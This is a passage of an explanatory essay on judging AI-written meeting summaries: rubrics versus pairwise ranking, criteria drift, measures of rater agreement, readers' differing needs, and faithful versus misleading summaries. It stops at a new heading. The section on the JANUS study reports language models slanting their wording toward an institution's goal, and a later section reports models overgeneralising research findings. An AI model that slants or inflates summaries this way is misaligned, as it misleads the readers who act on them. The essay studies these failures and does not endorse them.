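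Most of the legal tasks involve research, analysis or drafting, but some involve writing a summary, such as an email telling a client what restrictions apply until a deal closes. All the judges were lawyers, so the experiment provides little evidence about readers who differ as much as an engineer and an auditor.

### Criteria that change as people read

Even people who want to write criteria may be unable to finish the list before they see some outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine software and machine-learning practitioners who had built products with language models. The participants judged how well GPT-3.5 had picked out and described well-known people and organisations in 100 tweets.

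The participants used EvalGen, a tool in which a language model suggests criteria and writes automatic checks for them. Users edit the criteria and mark outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match their marks. Each person had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud while working, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they marked, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. The participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. Another couldn't decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

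Priya's rubric could change in both ways. After seeing a summary that mentioned Tom's doubt about the test results, she might realise she needs to know about it before relying on those tests to check her repair. She might also relax her three-sentence limit if a fourth sentence turned out to be useful.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't completely determine their criteria before judging outputs, and they suspect that criteria may never fully settle. The study supports the first claim better than the second. Forty minutes is too short to distinguish criteria that never settle from criteria that settle after an hour. Most participants also worked on a task the researchers had chosen. Priya knows her own job, so her list may need less revision.

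It also isn't clear that every change was an improvement. Changing "all" to "most" might have corrected a rule that was too strict, or it might mean participants had got used to the model's mistakes. An evaluator who reads ten summaries that all leave out objections could stop expecting objections, which would be bad for the auditor.

Comparing doesn't remove this problem entirely. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked votes on 18 models that had not changed. For 17 of them, the share of voters who answered "both are bad" rose significantly, and the average rise across the models was 1.4 percentage points a month. This is evidence that voters' standards for an acceptable answer changed, though they may still have preferred the same answer in each pair.

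After a correction based on the votes for other unchanged models, the rise was only 0.19 points. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) uses a similar correction. People rate some of the same research ideas on two occasions, and the researchers subtract any change from the ratings of new ideas. Someone who uses a rubric for meeting summaries could likewise rescore a few old summaries every month.

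### What a rubric can do that a ranking can't

If the auditor compares X with Y, Y wins because it explains the choice of supplier. But Y leaves out Tom's doubt, so it is still a bad summary for an auditor. A comparison always produces a winner unless the judge can reject both, and the result doesn't show what the winner lacks. An auditor's rubric would show a 0 beside "reports objections that nobody answered", so the developer would know what to fix.

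A rubric also makes a judgement easier to check. If the finance director complains that a bad summary got a high score, someone can look at each criterion and find the one that was wrong, missing or worth too few points. A ranking records only which summaries were preferred. *SoK* (2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, describes comparison as the strongest alternative to rubrics for ranking answers but, for this reason, better suited to leaderboards than to exams.

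The third advantage is that a rubric can be reused. Priya can use hers again for next week's meeting if it leaves out the details of this week's, whereas a new summary has no rank until somebody compares it with others.

This also affects how long judging takes. At the lawyers' speeds, scoring ten outputs with a rubric would take 47 minutes, while comparing all 45 possible pairs would take 86. Bradley–Terry lets judges skip many of the pairs, and writing the rubric takes time too, but comparison is faster only when there are few outputs to judge.

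### Getting criteria out of choices and comments

People can recognise some qualities before they can name them, so a sensible approach is to collect their reactions first and write the criteria afterwards. Sun and colleagues did this with pairs of responses, and their learned criteria predicted people's choices almost as well as human-written rubrics did.

The learned criteria were weakest on questions about safety, where they picked the preferred answer 83.8% of the time, compared with 92.5% for human rubrics. This is probably because the important distinctions in those questions are rare. Tom's doubt could be missed for the same reason. If few of the meetings in the data contain an unanswered objection, a program that learns from choices is unlikely to create a criterion for one.

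Mixed audiences can also be a problem for learned criteria. *PReMISE* (2026) describes a method that keeps a criterion only if the preferred response does better on it often enough. This works well for removing criteria such as brevity, which may distinguish many pairs without predicting which response people prefer. But suppose a program uses this method to learn from the 100 employees who compared X and Y. "States the overspend" favours Y, but 60% of the employees preferred X, so the program would discard the finance director's most important criterion. To keep it, the program would have to learn from each group separately.

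One could also keep the criteria and learn only how much each matters to a given person. If Priya prefers a summary with her task but no launch date to one with the date but no task, the task must carry more weight for her. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tried this with 80 people who had both rated and compared language models' answers. Using at most four choices from each person, the method found weights consistent with the choices of 78 of them. This is a weak test, because four choices will seldom conflict and many different weights may fit them. Still, Priya could answer four such questions in a few minutes.

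Written comments contain more information than choices, because they include reasons. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, turned experts' comments on particular passages into rubrics in four steps:

1. A language model reads the comments and drafts a rubric that would explain them.
2. A model uses the rubric to predict what the expert would write about each passage.
3. A judge model scores each prediction from 0 to 10 against the real comment.
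4. Another model revises the criteria behind the bad predictions, and the process repeats for ten rounds.

For reviews of research proposals, the rubric grew from five items to nine. One new item penalised literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. Across nine tasks, the average score on new documents was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the rubric's first draft and 4.93 with its final version.

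Most of the gain came from seven tasks with artificial comments, which a model had written from an existing rubric and which therefore had a clear list of criteria to recover. On the two tasks with real comments, the scores rose only from 3.00 to 3.42 and from 7.98 to 8.71, presumably because real reviewers are less systematic.

Doctors' notes are closer to meeting summaries, since both condense a conversation. *From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) used clinicians' comments and star ratings from about 22,000 visits where software had written the notes. A language model proposed yes/no questions based on the comments. The researchers merged duplicates, dropped questions that a judge model couldn't apply reliably, and chose 25 that covered the comments with little overlap. For comparison, a model wrote ten questions without seeing any comments.

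Experts had compared 109 pairs of notes, and the ones they preferred scored significantly higher on the checklist built from comments, but not on the other checklist. The checklist built from comments had more questions, which may have helped it detect differences. The researchers say it needs further validation. Most of them worked for Abridge, the company that supplied the data.

Clinicians also have the advantage of having been in the room, unlike most readers of meeting summaries, so they can object when a note leaves out a symptom. Priya can't object to the omission of a bug she has never heard of. Comparing summaries helps because she can learn about the bug from X and then say that Y should have included it. If both leave it out, neither her choice nor her comment will reveal the omission, so someone with the transcript still has to check.

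Another way to combine the methods is to compare two texts on one criterion at a time. *CriterAlign* (2026) tests this on people's choices between pieces of computer code. Judge models that scored each piece separately on a list of criteria predicted between 47.5% and 50.3% of the choices. Comparing the pieces side by side on each criterion, using criteria from another method, gave 61.8% accuracy, slightly better than the 60.4% for comparison without criteria. Further refinements raised it to 66.3%.

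*From Relevance to Utility* (2026) tested a model on choosing between two sets of web search results. A rubric raised its agreement with people's choices from 68.7% to 79.3%. Removing the rubric's penalties lowered agreement by 6.5 points, while weighting every criterion equally lowered it by only 0.3.

These results suggest that rubrics and comparisons can be used together. People can write down much of what they want, but they write better criteria after seeing examples, and comparing examples is a good way to examine them. For meeting summaries, a practical procedure would be to draft Priya's rubric, show her a few pairs of summaries, ask her to explain each choice, and revise the rubric before using it.

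### An experiment that would settle it

It is still uncertain whether comparison picks up something that even a revised rubric misses. *JudgmentBench* can't settle this, because its lawyers used fixed rubrics and its quality levels came from a prompt. A better experiment would use real meetings, named readers and a standard that favours neither method.

Researchers could take 30 meetings and have several systems summarise each one for an engineer, a finance director and an auditor. They would vary length separately from content, so that judges couldn't succeed by picking the longer text. People who do each of these jobs, and who weren't at the meetings, would then judge the summaries written for their own role. The researchers would assign them at random to four groups with equal time:

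- The first group writes a rubric from the reader profile before seeing any summary, then applies it.
- The second does the same but may revise the rubric after reading ten summaries of other meetings.
- The third compares pairs of summaries without any criteria.
- The fourth compares pairs on each criterion of the second group's rubric, then chooses an overall winner.

Meanwhile, other engineers, finance managers and auditors would each use one of the summaries to plan the week, revise the forecast or audit the decision. For each role separately, the researchers would judge the groups' rankings by how well they predicted these people's results. Each judge would see several pairs from the same systems, so that the researchers could tell strong preferences from weak ones.

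If the first group predicted the results as well as the third, people could write down quality in advance. If only the second group did, people could write it down once they had seen examples. If the third group did better than the second, judges would be recognising something useful that they couldn't state, and the fourth group's results would show whether criteria help or hinder that recognition.

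The answer may well differ between readers. Priya needs a few definite facts, so a rubric written in advance could be enough for her. The auditor's needs are harder to predict, so comparing two summaries could help more, but only if at least one of them mentions Tom.

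## Do judges disagree by mistake or because readers need different things?

The judges in an experiment like that would often disagree, and the researchers would have to work out why. If an engineer gives summary X (the launch date and Priya's bug) 5 out of 5 and someone from finance gives it 1, one of them may have been careless. The instructions may also have been unclear, so that the engineer rated X as a message to Priya and the finance employee rated it as a record of the meeting. Or both may have understood the task and judged carefully, but need different things from a summary.

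*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls the first two causes noise, which researchers can usually reduce by correcting mistakes and rewriting the guidelines. It calls disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience signal, which researchers should record and analyse. Disagreement that comes from different needs is also signal, because it shows which readers a summary fails. In practice, the causes mix. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that ambiguous language can lead different groups to different readings. For example, if a rating form asks whether a summary has the "important" points, engineers may think of engineering and finance staff may think of money.

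### What an agreement coefficient measures

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two judges give the same verdict, but this can be high by chance. *PairPref* (2026), a test of when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a person's preferences, gives an extreme example. Two annotators agreed on 97.75% of one type of judgement. Nearly all their answers fell into one category, so two people answering at random at the same rates would have agreed on 97.77%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

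$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

which comes to −0.01 here, no better than chance. The annotators may still have worked carefully. There were just too few exceptions to show whether they would agree on them.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of judges and to scales where a 5 is further from a 1 than from a 4:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For marks out of 5, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two judges' marks for the same summary, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two marks in the collection. Alpha is 1 if the judges always agree, and 0 if two marks for the same summary differ as much, on average, as two marks picked at random.

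Suppose ten engineers and ten finance staff each rate X and a bland summary: "The team discussed the launch, the budget and a supplier." The engineers all give X a 5 and the finance staff all give it a 1. Everyone gives the bland summary a 3. Both summaries average 3, so the average doesn't show that X is excellent for half the readers.

The average squared difference is 8.42 for X and 0 for the bland summary, so $D_o$ is 4.21. Across all 40 marks, $D_e$ is 4.10. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4.21/4.10, or −0.03. A researcher who saw only that figure might well throw the marks away, but alpha is exactly 1 when calculated separately for the engineers and the finance staff.

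Suppose instead that the judges had tossed coins to choose between 5 and 1 for X, and that half of each group gave it a 5. Alpha would again be −0.03 for all 20 judges, but this time −0.06 within each group. So we can't use overall alpha to distinguish two groups of careful readers from 20 people tossing coins.

A high alpha is also ambiguous, because judges can agree by making the same mistake. If ten auditors all forgot to look for objections, they would agree perfectly about a summary that left out Tom's doubt.

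### Marking by group, and marking twice

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each label that a person gives as a measurement and list what can affect it. In their notation, the label that person *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* follows

$$Y_{ijt}\sim f(\mu_j+\delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

For summaries, the terms would mean the following:

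- $\mu_j$ is the judges' shared view of the summary.
- $\delta_{ij}$ is how far one judge's settled view differs from the shared one, as when a finance director has no use for X.
- $\beta_j$ is ambiguity that makes the summary hard for anyone to judge.
- $\rho_i$ is a habit, such as strictness, that a judge brings to every summary.
- $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a slip on one occasion, from tiredness or distraction.

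One round of marking can't separate a settled view from a slip. For that, the same people have to mark the same summaries again, after long enough to forget their first answers. An evaluator who also knows their jobs can then compare three averages. The figures here are invented:

| Marks compared | Average squared difference |
|---|---|
| One person's marks on two occasions | 1 |
| Marks by two people with the same job | 2 |
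| Marks by an engineer and a finance employee | 10 |

Of the 10 points of disagreement between an engineer and a finance employee, 1 comes from inconsistency and 1 from lasting differences between individuals, such as strictness, taste or how each person understood the form. The other 8 are associated with the difference in their jobs.

Those 8 points could still come from unclear instructions if each profession read the form in its own way. The evaluator can check by asking everyone to rate how useful the summary is for their own work and, separately, for Priya's. If the finance staff give X a 1 for their own work and a 5 for hers, they understand her needs but have different ones themselves. If they give it a 1 both times, they may not know what an engineer needs, and their marks for Priya's summaries are poor evidence.

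Real data usually contain several kinds of disagreement at once. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) had people rate the safety of 990 chatbot conversations. About a quarter of the conversations got similar numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" votes. The 19 people who took part in both phases were inconsistent over time, but levels of agreement still differed between American and Indian raters and between men and women. So inconsistency in individual judges doesn't rule out real group differences.

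The standard also affects who appears to be wrong. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, and gave their reasons. Two months later they reviewed everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written them. The reviews found many errors among the legitimate differences.

When Chew and colleagues counted any of these labels that differed from the majority view as an error, errors varied more between texts (a variance of 0.55) than between people (0.09). When they counted only the labels that people later rejected as their own mistakes, errors varied between people (1.41) but hardly at all between texts (almost 0). Four people are too few to estimate these variances well, but the contrast is large.

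### People choose different facts from the same text

Researchers had noticed how little people agree on what belongs in a summary long before anyone analysed judges this way. Van Halteren and Teufel (2003), in *Examining the consensus between human summaries*, collected 50 summaries of a BBC report on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. Each was about 100 words long and contained between 32 and 55 small pieces of information. The summaries contained 256 different pieces in total, but only three appeared in all 50, and these added up to "Fortuyn was murdered". Nineteen pieces appeared in at least half the summaries, and 45 appeared in at least 30%.

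The writers were 40 students and ten researchers, and none had a particular reader in mind. Some of the variation was also error. Of the 256 pieces of information, 87 were not in the article. Some of these were true things a writer happened to know, and others were misreadings, such as the claim that the police arrested the suspect at the scene.

The Document Understanding Conference produced similar results on a larger scale. In 2001, ten retired information analysts wrote reference summaries of news articles, and other analysts summarised the same material. Lin and Hovy (2002) report in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries* that one person's summary covered about 40% of another's content for single articles and about 29% for sets of articles. Some of the low overlap must be error, because judges sometimes changed their score when they compared the same sentence with the same piece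 of a reference a second time.

In *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation*, Harman and Over (2004) tried to separate the effect of who writes the reference from the effect of who judges the summary. In one experiment, a single judge scored each summary against two references by different people. For 50-word summaries, the two scores differed on average by 47.8% of the higher one. In another, three judges scored each summary against the same reference, and the highest and lowest scores differed by 47.6%. The choice of judge therefore mattered about as much as the choice of reference.

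In some pairs, the two references served different purposes. For a set of articles about military air crashes, one analyst wrote that crashes are more common than people suspect and that investigations always follow. Another listed the aircraft lost each year, from four F-16s in 1988 to 17 helicopters in 1990. The first summary would suit someone who wanted to understand the subject, and the second would suit someone compiling statistics.

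If judges' needs differ, different judges should favour different systems. Harman and Over found little sign of this in 2003, when four people each wrote a reference summary for every set of articles and judged the systems' summaries against it. Some judges were much stricter than others, but particular pairings of judge and system accounted for under 3% of the variation in scores, which was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that differing needs were not a major cause of disagreement in those evaluations. It has little bearing on X and Y, because every system was answering the same question and none was writing for an engineer or a finance director.

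People can disagree even when there is very little to choose from. Daumé and Marcu asked people to merge two sentences into one that kept only the important information, and found no measurable agreement on what was important. In *A Novel ILP Framework for Summarizing Content with High Lexical Variety* (2018), crowd workers comparing summaries matched the majority verdict between 46% and 50% of the time, when random clicking would have given 45.7%. Answers so close to random can't show that the workers needed different things. The workers hadn't seen the original text, and the comparisons may have been too hard.

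### Shorter summaries vary more

Length explains part of the variation. A writer who can include only two of the project meeting's six facts has 15 possible selections, and two writers may choose no facts in common. With room for five, there are only six possible selections, and any two share at least four facts.

In *On the Subjectivity of Human Authored Short Summaries* (Kolluru and Gotoh, 2005), a linguist, a manager, a physicist and a researcher on meetings each summarised 51 broadcast news stories in about 15 words and wrote questions that their own summaries answered. A judge then tried to answer each person's questions using the other three people's summaries. The judge found a relevant answer 47% of the time, a partly relevant one 14%, and no answer 35%. For a story about the science of love, one person wrote about status and looks, while another wrote only that culture and chemistry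 both play a role.

The people who wrote the longest summaries answered the most questions. Kolluru and Gotoh concluded that the length limit mattered more than the writer's character, but they had only one judge, whose own opinions could have affected the result.

The conference data also suggest that people disagree more about short summaries. Pairs of references shared 15% of their distinct words at 50 words and 20% at 200. This is weak evidence by itself, because longer texts are more likely to share common words like "of" and "but". But the effect of changing the reference also fell with length, from 47.8% to 42.5%, and the effect of changing the judge fell from 47.6% to 37.1%. So people who don't know who a summary is for are most likely to disagree about short ones like Priya's, which has three sentences.

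### Giving everyone the same need

If different needs cause some disagreement, giving everyone the same need should reduce it. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Neural Text Summarization*. Five people summarised each of 100 news articles and highlighted the sentences they had used. In one condition, they chose whatever they thought most important. In the other, their summary had to answer three questions that other people had written about the article.

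| Sentences per article | Free choice | Three questions to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by at least one person | 5.41 | 4.52 |
| Highlighted by at least three | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| Highlighted by all five | 0.03 | 0.25 |

A majority supported 12% of the sentences that anyone had highlighted when people chose freely, and 31% when they had the questions. So a shared purpose greatly increased agreement, but most highlighted sentences still lacked majority support. Some of this disagreement may have been harmless, since two sentences in a news article can contain the same answer.

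Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, ran a larger test on requests to language models. Many requests leave out who is asking and why. For example, a good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person has high blood pressure. They took 3,580 requests from five collections and kept the 1,881 for which three language models agreed that more context would help. The models then wrote about nine follow-up questions per request, each with possible answers, to supply that context. People who checked a sample rated about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

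Judges compared responses from three pairs of models in three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the judges had any context. In the second, only the judges had it. In the third, the models also had it when they wrote their responses. Three people judged each of 100 examples for each pair and setting, for a total of 2,700 ratings. Five judge models also judged all 1,881 requests. The table shows how often a judgement matched the majority verdict.

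| Judges and models compared | No context | Judges have it | Judges and models have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| People: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| People: Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Judge models: GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| Judge models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
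| Judge models: Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |

Malaviya and colleagues describe the gains as roughly 3 to 10 points for judge models and 3 to 5 for people, though one of the people's gains was 8.7 points. All six of the judge models' gains were statistically significant, but only the 8.7-point gain was significant among the people's six.

Measuring how often judges match the majority overstates their agreement, because each judge's own vote counts toward the majority. Three people choosing at random would score 75% if they never called a tie, and 63% if they chose a tie as often as each response. The people in this experiment scored between 66% and 76%, so they may have agreed little better than chance even with context. Once the judge models had context, they almost never called a tie and scored above the 69% that five random judges would score without ties.

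Context also changed which model won. Without it, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When both the judges and the models had it, people preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. But the responses had also changed, so this reversal doesn't show that people judged differently. Giving context only to the judges is a cleaner test because the responses stay the same. In that setting, the judge models' preferences reversed for all three pairs, while people's preferences didn't reverse for any of them.

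Judges with context relied less on style. In the reasons they wrote for their choices, the share about surface features such as tone, format and length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. GPT-4o sorted the reasons, so the figure depends on its classification.

Responses written without context still suited some readers better than others. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated GPT-4o's default responses as more suitable for people with a basic understanding of a topic than for experts, and more suitable for Western and better-off readers than for others. Its ratings correlated with people's at between 0.28 and 0.65. A summary written for no particular reader could likewise favour whichever readers the model's defaults suit.

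### Understanding the reader or ticking boxes?

The gain in agreement may have come partly from how judges used the context. Malaviya and colleagues told the judge models to check whether each response took account of every follow-up answer, and to choose the response that satisfied more of them. Human judges also had to check each answer before giving an overall preference. Two judges who use the same checklist will often agree, even if it doesn't describe what anyone needs.

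Several results fit this objection. Malaviya and colleagues themselves suggest that judge models gained more because they checked the constraints systematically. The judge models' ties fell from 6–8% of verdicts to under 1%, as one would expect if they were comparing two counts. People, by contrast, called more ties in two of the three pairs. *SCORE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate answers without references, also found that people agreed more on concrete details than on broader qualities. Two annotators' ratings of relevance correlated at only 0.22.

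More detailed instructions don't always raise agreement. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), which covers answers to medical questions, they sometimes brought a judge model closer to experts on correctness, but shorter instructions worked better for relevance.

Checking a summary against a list is not necessarily a fault. Priya's rubric is a list, and it directs a judge to look for her task and its deadline, which she needs. The danger is that all the judges agree on the wrong list. Language models invented the contexts in this experiment, so no real reader's satisfaction could show whether the judges had improved.

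Two extra groups of judges would help show why agreement rose. One group would read the context as a short paragraph and then say which response is better. If their agreement rose as much as the original judges' did, knowing the reader would be enough to explain the gain. The other group would check the responses against a list of the same length taken from someone else's request. If their agreement rose as much, the checking itself would explain the gain.

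The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer ones. Most of its requests were not for summaries, although one asked for a summary of recent work on mRNA. The nearest later result is from *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which tested judge models on 60 responses involving private information. The judges agreed more with one another, and with the researchers' own labels, after seeing how people had annotated responses to the same request. This suggests that examples of people's judgements can also give judges a common standard, but it doesn't show whether that standard matches a particular reader's needs.

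### How much disagreement comes from need

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt to classify disagreements. They examined two datasets of people's choices between chatbot answers, in which 39% and 24% of the pairs had conflicting preferences. They judged that over 75% of the disagreements were influenced by matters such as an answer's complexity or length, or by a request that left too much open. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

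That 75% doesn't measure how often readers need different things. Length was the most common cause, and a preference for long answers may be only a matter of taste. Unclear requests, the cause most similar to not saying who the reader is, contributed to 20% and 22% of disagreements. A disagreement can have several causes, so we can't tell from these shares how many would disappear if the requests were clear. The researchers also had to infer the causes from the answers, and they agreed only moderately when they classified the same examples (a kappa of about 0.6).

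Experiments that supply the missing information give lower figures. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, giving context to the judges alone cut the share of judgements that went against the majority from 31% to 27% for people, a drop of about an eighth, and from 32% to 22% for judge models, a drop of just under a third. Some of the reduction may be due to the checklist, but better descriptions of the readers might have lowered the share further. Missing information also explained little of the disagreement among the HealthBench physicians, only about 3% of the variation.

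These studies don't support a single percentage for how much disagreement over summaries comes from readers' different needs. Those needs probably cause some of it, but a good deal would probably remain even if all the judges had the same reader in mind. Most of the studies used judges with no personal stake in the text, so they probably understate how much an engineer and a finance director would differ over a summary of their own meeting. A company could estimate this itself by asking ten engineers and ten finance directors to score the same summaries twice, a month apart.

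## Is any part of quality the same for every reader?

Engineers and finance directors scoring the same summaries would probably disagree about which facts to include, but they might still agree that everything in a summary should be true. Some evaluations are based on the assumption that every summary must be faithful and only the choice of content depends on the reader. For *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three language models summarise 200 clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and payers. The instructions differed by audience, but Williams applied one standard of faithfulness to all 1,800 summaries. Unsupported claims were the main fault in the summaries from all three models.

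The view is harder to apply than it sounds, because a summary can mislead its reader without containing a false sentence. For the project meeting, it helps to use these definitions:

- A *false* statement misreports the source or the world.
- A *misleading* summary contains only true statements but leads its reader to a wrong conclusion that affects what they do.
- A *harmless* omission or addition doesn't change what the reader does.

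Only the definition of a false statement leaves out the reader. The table applies the definitions to four hard cases from the meeting.

| Case | False | True but possibly misleading | Harmless, at least to Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's doubt | "Nobody questioned the test results." | A list of open questions with only call recording on it | No mention of Tom |
| Call recording | "The team will record customer calls." | "The team discussed recording customer calls." | No mention of the proposal |
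| The £40,000 | "The project is on budget." | "The project is slightly over budget." | "The project is over budget." |
| An added explanation | "The login bug exposed customers' passwords." | "The login bug has locked out 200 customers." (True, but nobody at the meeting said so) | "A login bug is a fault in how users sign in." |

### A proposal reported as a decision

"The team will record customer calls" is false for every reader. Priya may not care about the error, and her rubric could reasonably deduct fewer points for it than the finance director's. But she might still forward the sentence to whoever runs the phone system.

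It can be harder to tell whether such a sentence is false at all. When Gibson compared White House tapes with attendees' notes, some of the "decisions" in the notes were proposals that nobody had objected to. Suppose someone at the project meeting had said "let's record the calls, then" and nobody had answered. An engineer might count that as a decision, while an auditor might want to see a vote. They would disagree about what the company treats as a decision, which the company could settle with one rule for every reader. A writer could also avoid the disagreement by reporting that someone made the proposal and nobody objected.

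"The team discussed recording customer calls" is true but omits the outcome. Priya would do nothing after reading it, but the finance director might set money aside in case the team had agreed, so the director's summary needs to add "but decided nothing".

### Leaving out Tom's doubt

Summary X doesn't mention Tom's doubt about the tests. Priya has no reason to think a two-sentence note covers the whole meeting, so she draws no conclusion about the test results. An auditor who finds formal minutes with a list of open questions will assume the list is complete. If it includes call recording but not Tom's doubt, the auditor will conclude nobody raised a concern about the tests. The omission could hurt Priya too, if she plans to check her repair with the tests Tom doubted.

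News previews can also mislead by omission. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) finds that missing background is by far the most common cause. Adding the missing background or condition was often enough to prevent the wrong inference, but previews that misled about cause, timing or scale often needed more rewriting. Tom's doubt is easy to add, since "Tom questioned the test results and got no answer" is only nine words.

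Omissions can do more damage when someone uses summaries to compare people. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) reports that AI transcription tools are spreading rapidly in social work and warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews their output properly. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested summaries of real care notes about 617 older people in London. A language model made a second version of each note with only the person's gender reversed. Four models then summarised both versions, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the summarising model.

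Llama 3 showed no significant differences between its summaries about men and those about women. Google's Gemma used more physical-health terms for men than for women (15,065 against 14,391) and more mental-health terms (3,623 against 3,351). In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Both descriptions are true, but a care manager who read them might well decide that the man needed help sooner. The woman's daughter would lose nothing, because she already knew the diagnoses.

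Rickman also searched for medical terms that the notes didn't contain and found only 18 cases across all four models, so omission explains most of the difference. But not every pair was accurate. In one, the man was "unable" to receive chemotherapy, while for the woman it was "not recommended", which is a different claim. Both models were small and from 2024, and Rickman didn't test whether care managers made different decisions. The method is still useful because an evaluator who checks one summary against one set of notes would probably miss this kind of bias.

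### From £40,000 to "slightly over budget"

If a £100,000 budget is overspent by £40,000, "slightly over budget" is plainly false, because the overspend is 40%. For a £4 million budget it is 1%, so "slightly" is defensible, but the finance director still has to find £40,000, and the word suggests that this can wait. Priya doesn't have to find the money, so "slightly over budget" is all she needs to know.

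*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured how models change their wording when somebody has an interest in the reader's decision. Each of its 160 scenarios has a person making a decision, an institution with a goal, and six facts, three for the goal and three against it. A model summarises the facts twice, once as neutral support for the decision and once with the goal in its instructions. These instructions don't ask it to mislead anyone.

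Two of the five measures apply directly to the overspend:

$$\text{number loss}=1-\frac{\text{source numbers kept}}{\text{source numbers}}\qquad \text{framing}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i$$

Here *n* is the number of times the summary mentions a fact. For each mention, $\phi_i$ is 1 if the wording favours the goal, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it works against the goal.

Suppose a project manager wants the board to keep funding the project. Summary Y mentions three facts with three numbers: £40,000, 15% and two weeks. If its first sentence becomes "The project is slightly over budget", number loss and framing both rise from 0 to 1/3. An evaluator who only checked whether the summary mentions the overspend, the supplier and the delay would notice no change.

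Giannouris and colleagues found much the same pattern in 12 model configurations, including GPT-5.4. On average, the models included over 98% of the facts on both sides, with or without a goal. With a goal, the framing score rose by 0.20, equivalent to one mention in five moving from neutral to favourable wording. Favourable facts also came before unfavourable ones about 11 percentage points more often. In one kind of change they describe, a maximum of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900". The shifts were strongest in media, workplace and financial scenarios and close to zero in legal ones for most models. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) likewise argues that standard metrics largely miss changes of perspective in news summaries.

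*JANUS* used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge framing, although the model agreed substantially with manual checks. The scores also describe only the wording, not the decisions readers went on to make. Most meeting software presumably has no goal like those in the experiment, but a company could easily add one by asking for minutes that reassure the client.

### The same sentence, read more or less broadly

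Readers can also understand the same words differently. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate how widely 18 research findings applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. Some findings were in the past tense or had a hedge such as "might". Others were generics, which are statements without a quantity, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events."

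Psychologists gave generics ratings 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers gave ratings 0.48 points lower. So a sentence that a specialist reads with the usual reservations may suggest to a patient that a drug works for nearly everyone. The question didn't separate how people read the sentence from what they believe about research, so part of the gap may come from those beliefs.

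Models often write such sentences when they summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries turned limited claims into generic ones, the past tense into the present, or findings into recommendations. One trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and left out the dose, the comparison and the 26 weeks.

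Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When ChatGPT-4o was instructed to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Expert doctors had summarised 100 full medical articles for a professional digest. When OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models summarised the same articles, the odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high. The study tested Claude models only on abstracts, and their summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals in how often they contained broad claims. All these models are now old.

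Peters and Chin-Yee call overgeneralisation a subtle form of hallucination, which would make it a kind of false statement. That fits "safe", since the trial conclusion they quote doesn't mention safety. Their method also counts changing "coffee did not result in" more irregular heartbeats to "does not significantly increase" them, and the description fits that change less well. A cardiologist would read both versions as the result of one trial, but a patient who drinks a lot of coffee might take the present tense as permission. Their count therefore includes false claims, true claims that mislead some readers, and changes that make no practical difference.

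### Adding what nobody at the meeting said

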